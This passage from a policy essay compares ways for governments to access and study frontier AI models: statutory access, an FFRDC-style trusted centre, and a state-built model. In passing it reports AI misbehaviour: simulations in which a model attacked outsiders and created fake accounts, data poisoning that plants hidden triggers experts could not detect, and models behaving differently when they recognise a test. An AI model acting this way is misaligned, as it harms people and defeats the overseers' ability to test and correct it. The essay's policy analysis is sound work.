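Findings about how a model behaves may carry over to other models even less well than findings about what it can do. In the institute's simulations, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in most runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, almost never did. If one Claude model's behavior predicts so little about the next one's, an experiment on a Llama model cannot show how often either Claude model would attack.

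At least one result on small models has held for larger ones. In the poisoning experiment, nearly the same number of documents was enough across a twentyfold range of model sizes. That is encouraging, but the largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 200 times as many. The persuasion study is also encouraging, because training methods that worked on a small model mattered more than scale.

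Open-weight models also tend to catch up after jumps in capability. When UK AISI measured GLM-5.2, it warned that later open-weight models might not match the jump made by Mythos Preview, which in April became the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. By September GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the dangers of open weights, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A government laboratory that wanted to study the internals of such a system had to ask Anthropic in April but could download one in September.

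Methods seem to carry over to new models better than measurements do. An attack rate applies only to the model it was measured on, and the next release can make it useless. But a tester can take any model that the developer allows it to train and try to restore a hidden ability with one correct answer. A laboratory could develop its methods on open-weight models for months, then borrow a closed model briefly to see whether they still work. It would need much less access from the frontier companies, but still some, because it can only find out whether a method has stopped working by testing it on the newest model.

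### Whose open-weight models?

Most of the best open-weight models come from China. Raschka found that the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Western laboratory that refused to use Chinese models would be about three months further behind, but using them would make it dependent on Moonshot and Z.ai continuing to publish.

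This dependence is less restrictive than reliance on a borrowed model, because neither company can withdraw weights that a laboratory has already downloaded, and an office in Washington cannot switch them off. But the Chinese companies decide whether and when to release the next set. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and it could have withheld them permanently.

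A laboratory also has to decide how far to trust what it downloads. A suspicious user can read the code of ordinary open-source software, but *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) argues that this does not work for language models, and that users still have to trust the developer even when it publishes everything about a model. UK AISI's own experiments support this. About 250 documents can plant a hidden trigger, and a skilled team with the full weights could not reliably pick out models that were hiding something.

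This is a smaller problem for research than it sounds. A scientist who studies a model as a specimen on an isolated machine does not need to trust it, and a hidden trigger would be an interesting finding, though it could also distort an experiment unnoticed. The risk is more serious if the laboratory wants the model to do real work, such as grading other models' transcripts or helping with classified research.

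American open-weight models reduce the worry about hidden triggers, but using them means accepting those three months. The Energy Department will have Genesis-Science-1, though only for science. Ergo is a general model that any government laboratory can hold. Amazon is no more obliged than Moonshot to publish its next model, but the US government could much more easily pay Amazon to do so.

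## Three ways to reduce the dependence

Open-weight models give a government laboratory plenty to study, but it still needs a company's permission to work on the newest closed ones. Parliament could remove that need by giving UK AISI a legal right to access them. A government could also set up a centre that companies trust with their secrets because it never competes with them. The most expensive option is for one state, or several together, to train a frontier model of their own.

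### A legal right of access

British MPs have worried about UK AISI's access to models almost since it opened. In 2024 the Commons science committee raised reports that the institute could not obtain some developers' models, according to Computer Weekly. The committee also said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if any regulator lacked the powers it needed. Ministers kept the arrangement voluntary. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Narayan told MPs the institute was already receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before launch, but did not rule out a law. Less than two months later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without lending it to the institute.

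The voluntary system had already failed once when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November. The MPs praise UK AISI's work but point out that companies' goodwill cannot guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about an incident. They think a government that answers to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts, which is hard to do with only the information companies choose to share.

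Several of the committee's ten gaps concern powers the wartime government had over its contractors. Besides the lack of a right to see models, the MPs list a lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, weak controls on training and on internal use before release, and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. They do not expect an access law alone to be enough, and suggest combining rules on known risks with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

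A British law requiring companies to share their models would have changed the events of September only in part. It would have given Anthropic a good reason to refuse the White House's request. But in June the Commerce Department had issued a binding directive, and if it issued another that covered British testers, Anthropic would have to break one country's law to obey the other's. It would very likely obey the United States, where it has its headquarters and most of its staff. The reversal in October did not settle this either. As The Straits Times describes it, American companies may now share their models with Britain early, but they are not required to.

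The British government's main objection is that a law could backfire. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed one. He said no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials fear UK AISI would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Reynolds also said that making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law, according to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

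Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Foreign drug companies already accept similar terms, since they must give Britain's medicines regulator their trial data before selling a new drug there.

AI companies have responded to national rules in both ways. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made changes, and restored access about four weeks later. In 2024 Meta held back its next image-reading models from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation. Companies seem reluctant to leave a rich market for long but willing to launch there late.

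A late launch would matter little to most British users, but it would matter to UK AISI, because a company could release a model in the United States, send it to London afterwards, and still comply with a law that applied only to sales in Britain. Reynolds's fear is therefore probably exaggerated about the British market but reasonable about early access, because companies give it voluntarily and can sell their models without it.

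#### What the European Union can demand

The EU already has a right of access under its 2024 AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under *Article 92* (European Commission), it can evaluate a model when a company's documents do not show whether the company is complying with the law. It can also evaluate models to investigate risks to the Union as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the annotated copy of *Article 92* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

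The EU AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* identifies the right to demand access as the most significant part of the Office's evaluation power.

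Critics of compulsory access expect it to be shallow. A company that resents an inspection can obey the letter of the law and give the inspectors little more than its customers get. Article 92 itself left room for this, because it mentions only connections for sending the model questions and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In July the Commission removed much of the ambiguity with European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out what an evaluator may ask for:

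- the model's weights and source code, and access to the systems that host it
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees
- a minimum speed, so that a company cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for serious tests
- an end to logging of what the evaluators do, where the evaluation has to stay confidential

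The logging rule addresses a problem that voluntary testers often have. When they run their questions on a company's servers, the company can read the questions and train its next model on them.

On paper, the EU's right goes deeper than the access that any developer has publicly given UK AISI. An evaluator with these permissions could check directly whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The regulation is less helpful for finding out why training produced a behaviour, because its list does not include training data, partly trained versions or the chance to repeat a stage of training with something changed. The AI Office could argue that it should have these things because employees do. A company's lawyers would presumably answer that a partly trained version is not the model under evaluation.

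The office's power to evaluate models has practical limits. The office has to consult a board of member states before an evaluation, and each request for access has to give its legal basis, reasons and deadline. The power is for investigations and does not give the office a standing right to see every new model before launch. The Commission can hire outside experts, but it has to consider any contracts they had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible but may deter some of the people who know frontier models best.

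Compelled access also comes without the help that a willing company gives. Someone who receives a large model and its code can run it but may not know which of its many saved settings the company used in public, or what caused an odd result. Anthropic's engineers explain such things to testers they like working with. The legal power is only four months old, so it is too early to say whether the EU will learn more through compelled access than the UK does through voluntary access.

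The EU law offers Britain one way round Reynolds's objection. If Parliament asked for the same access as the Commission, on the same terms, a company that had prepared for an EU evaluation would save very little by leaving Britain. This would work less well if the company had decided to launch late in both places.

eWeek raises a further problem for anyone drafting a British law, which is whether a duty to submit to testing would cover only the model itself or also an agent, meaning the model together with its tools, passwords and network connections. Mythos 5 could create fake accounts in July only because UK AISI had given it internet access. A law that covered the bare model would miss most of what went wrong, but a law that covered every agent would reach thousands of businesses that build agents on other companies' models.

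Neither the EU's approach nor Byrne's deals well with models that a company uses only internally. Both work through the market, and a company that keeps its best model in its California offices has not sold that model in Britain or France. The committee's MPs identified internal use as a gap, but a British law would struggle to close it.

If an evaluation finds something alarming, the AI Office can do more than UK AISI. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the company has broken the Act. It can also ask a company to reduce a serious risk. But the company still decides how to change the model, much as a carmaker redesigns its own brakes after the American car safety agency demands a recall. Outsiders would then need to test the model again to find out whether the change had worked or had only taught the model to recognise the evaluation.

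### A trusted centre that judges what others build

Companies keep outsiders away from their models partly because their training methods are worth billions of dollars to a competitor. American defence contractors have the same worry, and the federal government found a partial solution several decades ago.

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a private organisation that a federal agency sponsors for long-term work. Under the procurement rule *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, it meets a need that the agency's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as well. It gets access to government and supplier data "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship", including sensitive or commercially secret data. In return it must work in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor.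 The government does not intend it to use what it learns to compete with private companies, and it generally may not bid against them for federal work.

For many years, the rule was section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. *FAR Part 35* (2025), part of a rewrite of that rulebook, gives these centres their own subpart, with sections on setting up, reviewing and closing them.

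Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and Lincoln Laboratory are all FFRDCs that design technology. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit in California, is a better model for AI testing because it mostly evaluates technology that others design.

The Aerospace Corporation exists because missile companies distrusted the firm that oversaw their work. In 1954 the US Air Force hired a young company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to oversee the engineering of its first long-range ballistic missile, the Atlas. This let Ramo-Wooldridge see other companies' designs. The air force barred it from making missile parts, but the other companies still disliked opening their files to a possible competitor, especially after it merged with a parts manufacturer in 1958. A congressional committee recommended giving the work to a non-profit body, and the Aerospace Corporation opened in June 1960. Its first president was Ivan Getting,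 who had been at the jamming test of the SCR-584 radar.

Aerospace's engineers receive drawings, software and test results from the companies that build military rockets and satellites. They repeat important calculations with their own methods, follow the hardware through its tests, and advise the military before a launch on whether the rocket is ready. Contractors can show them a cracked part without worrying that Aerospace will use the knowledge to win the next contract.

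The failures of three Titan IV missions in a row between August 1998 and April 1999 show why this kind of checking is needed. In the last, someone had typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 into the upper stage's software, which left a military communications satellite worth about $800 million in a useless orbit. Engineers at the launch site had noticed strange readings but did not pursue them, and the outside firm that checked the software had not tested the number that would be used in flight. A review for the air force in 1999 recommended rebuilding the government's own checks on launches, which it had cut back earlier in the decade.

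A similar centre for AI would hold confidential material from several developers. It could read their training records, compare their methods for detecting misbehaviour, and tell one company about a gap in its monitoring without revealing how another had closed the same gap. UK AISI can already do some of this, but each company decides case by case how much to show. The Commerce Department has experience with the legal form, since NIST, CAISI's parent body, has since 2014 sponsored a cybersecurity FFRDC run by the non-profit MITRE. The centre would be outside the civil service, so it could pay more than CAISI can, and this might also protect its staff from changes of director like those at CAISI in 2026. Britain has no such legal category and would have to write the terms into a contract or a statute.

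A strict version of the conflict-of-interest rule would make it hard for CAISI to accept the computing time that Anthropic promised in June, because a company it was judging would be paying part of its bills. The rule would also require UK AISI to reconsider letting Anthropic and Amazon back its research grants. A centre might accept such help despite the conflict, as the government bodies do now, but people would then have less reason to trust it.

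Staff who leave are a harder problem in AI than in rocketry. Someone who has read the training records of three frontier developers could probably double their salary by joining a fourth. Rocket engineers also know secrets, but a competitor would need years and a factory to use most of them, whereas an AI company could try a new training recipe within days. The centre could make people wait before joining a developer, but some good researchers would then refuse to work at the centre.

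#### What if the state is not the main customer?

Military contractors opened their files to Aerospace because the air force was paying for the rockets. It could refuse to launch any rocket its advisers distrusted, and the contractors had no other buyer for ballistic missiles. AI companies sell to millions of customers and can afford to lose the US Defense Department as one of them. In July 2025 the department announced AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, about what Anthropic spent on computing every two days in the summer of 2026.

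SpaceX already had commercial customers when it asked the air force for permission to launch military satellites on its Falcon 9. The air force spent more than $60 million and assigned about 150 people to checking the rocket, with help from Aerospace, and approved it in May 2015. SpaceX put up with two years of scrutiny because military launches were worth a lot of money to it. So a state does not have to be a company's main customer, but it has to offer the company enough to make the inspection worthwhile.

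That case also shows how judging a system can turn into designing it. A review led by a retired general, Larry Welch, found that the air force had treated the approval as a detailed design review and had asked for changes to the rocket and even to the company's organisation. SpaceX had expected the air force to accept more of its existing practice. A competent AI centre would run into the same dispute, since people who find a flaw usually have views about how to fix it.

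A government could offer AI companies something other than purchases, such as a licence to operate. The American nuclear regulator has kept its own inspectors permanently at power stations since the late 1970s. It does not buy the electricity, but operators let the inspectors in because they cannot run a reactor without a licence. Anthropic's promises of wider access in June, when the export controls ended, followed a similar pattern. A trusted centre would therefore work much better with legal power behind it, and companies would resist that power less if the people using it could not profit from what they saw.

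Prime Minister Burnham has suggested a version of this. In the transcript published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he says that independent experts should be able to check how well developers manage the risks, with these experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Experts inside a company could see the records of how its staff use an unreleased model. A law on sales in Britain would probably not cover that use. They could also ask staff what a strange log entry meant.

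Embedded experts who work alongside a company's staff every day may start to share their view of what is acceptable. Regulators usually deal with this by moving inspectors between sites. The other difficulty is publishing what the experts find. Byrne told Burnham at the same hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. A centre on the Aerospace model would not solve this and might make it worse, because contractors tell Aerospace a great deal on the understanding that its findings go to the military and mostly stay there. Such a centre would probably know much more than UK AISI does, but the public would learn less from it than it now learns from UK AISI.

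### A frontier model built by one state or several

A state that trained its own frontier model would not need anyone's permission to study it. It could stop training halfway, remove some of the data and start again, or give the same model to two teams with competing theories of why it lies. It could also keep the model if its relationship with a contractor or an ally broke down.

Parliament has discussed the idea for some time, mostly for other reasons. In 2024 a House of Lords committee asked the government to explore a "sovereign" (British-controlled) large language model built to the highest security and ethical standards, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of its report. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) covered another parliamentary report, published in July 2026 after the American restrictions on Anthropic's models,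 which warned that foreign powers could take key technologies away.

These arguments are mainly about supply. A scientist who loses access to Mythos 5 needs another model that can do the same work, and a good open-weight model on a British supercomputer would often be enough. Safety researchers need to control how the model is trained, so a state would still have a reason to train its own even if nobody ever cut off its access to others.

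Switzerland has gone some way towards this on a small scale. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion weights, together with its data, training code and partly trained versions. Its creators trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate of the compute a model needs is

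training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4 took roughly eighty times as many. The Swiss researchers have every ability that UK AISI lacks, but over a model that nobody is worried about. Apertus would be a good place to study how a model picks up a habit from its data. It could not show why Mythos 5 attacked a programmer over a piece of malicious code, because a model of that size probably could not have carried out the attack.

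#### Cost and talent

Several governments could share the cost. If ten of them each contributed £500 million, the amount Britain set aside in its last Budget, they would have about $6.5 billion, or two months of Anthropic's recent spending on computing. The United States could afford far more by itself. In 2025 it spent about $19 billion on its nuclear weapons programme, about half of what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its recent rate. The American government could therefore probably pay for a frontier model if it considered one as important as its nuclear weapons, but Britain could not, even if it gave up a good deal of other spending.

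The best-known example of states sharing a laboratory is CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, which twelve European countries set up in 1954. CERN has design authority, much as the Rad Lab did. Its Large Hadron Collider steers particles with 1,232 large magnets, which three companies built to the laboratory's design. But the collider first ran in September 2008, nearly 14 years after CERN's member states approved it in December 1994. At their recent pace, frontier training runs would grow more than a hundredfold while a consortium spent even three years agreeing on its machine.

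Money would not automatically attract the right people. The wartime laboratories recruited physicists whose alternatives were mostly university posts and military service, while researchers who can train frontier models now have several companies to choose from that pay extremely well.

Groves had a similar problem with reactors and solved it by hiring DuPont. A government could likewise pay an experienced developer to train its model and hand over everything, including the developer's recipes, but no frontier company has shown any sign of wanting to give those away. A smaller company might agree, as Arcee partly has, but it would bring less of the missing knowledge.

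#### Racing and the purpose of the model

People who fear an AI arms race see a state-built model as a step towards one. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang replied in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 that China would treat such a project as a bid for permanent dominance, and might race to compete with it or sabotage it. Even if a government said its model was only for safety research, foreign intelligence agencies would have little reason to believe it. The government's own military might also want to use the model.

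One of the two main replies is that the companies are already racing, so one more slow and cautious competitor would add very little. This is fair if the state's model stays well behind the frontier, and a government could promise to keep it there. But the further behind it stays, the less researchers can learn from it about the systems that worry them. The other reply is to make the project international. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium to develop the most advanced AI, whose members would ban anyone else from developing it. That would end the race if every important country joined and kept its word. It would also put an unusually powerful technology in one institution, so its members would have to trust each other much more than CERN's do.

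Another objection is that governments usually buy technologies with many uses. A gun-aiming radar had one purpose and one kind of customer, so the state had to specify it. A general AI model is more like a spreadsheet program, which nobody expects the Treasury to design for itself, and companies already spend far more on building such models than a government would. The Energy Department already follows this principle when it adapts models built by others.

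GPS is an exception to this pattern. The US military specified the satellites, contractors built them, and the system now guides phones and tractors worldwide. But when the programme started in 1973, no company was offering satellite navigation, and the military needed it regardless of what anyone else did. The case for a state model is weaker on both counts, because AI companies are competing hard to sell general models, and governments can already buy them.

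A government cannot currently buy a frontier model complete with its history. The better answer to this objection is probably to change what the government orders. An agency could commission a training run and require the weights, the partly trained versions, the records and the right to repeat any stage, just as the short-form patent clause gave the wartime government the inventions it had paid for. At last year's scale, the computing for the final run would cost roughly $700 million. With one or two such contracts, a state would get a model that it could study as thoroughly as Apertus and that was much closer to the frontier, without employing the people who built it. A developer might accept such a deal for an old recipe that its competitors had already overtaken.

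Even a successful project would only partly solve the government's problem. The government would have design authority over its own model, but the public would still use OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and findings about the government's model might not apply to theirs. To check the models people use, the government would still have to ask the companies for access, and they would now be sharing their secrets with a competitor.

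### How far each proposal goes

The table compares what each proposal would give back to a government body. The entries for legal access assume terms like the EU's.

| Ability | Legal right of access | Trusted centre | State-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a company's newest model before launch | In principle, though a company could launch elsewhere first | Yes, while companies have a reason to cooperate | No |
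| Look inside the weights | Yes, if the evaluator asks for it | Probably, on the company's premises | Yes, for the state's own model |
| Find out how training shaped the model | Partly, from documents | Mostly, from records and staff | Yes, including by repeating the training |
| Have a flaw fixed | Can require a remedy or block sales, but the company designs the fix | Can only recommend | Yes, for the state's own model |
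| Specify the next model | No | No | Yes, for the state's own model |
| Keep the model after a quarrel | No | No | Yes |

The proposals would also take very different amounts of time. Parliament could pass an access law in a year or so, and a minister could immediately propose embedded experts to the companies. A state starting from scratch would need several years to build a frontier model, which is a long time given the warnings Burnham is receiving from UK AISI. A government that expected trouble soon would have to begin with access, even if it believed it would eventually learn more from a model of its own.

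Doing all three at once would require at least two institutions. Companies open their files to an FFRDC because it does not compete with them, so a body that trained a state model could not also read Anthropic's training records. The nuclear weapons programme is a partial precedent for separating the jobs, since Los Alamos and Livermore design their own weapons and review each other's. They can do that because both work for the same government, which already owns all the designs.
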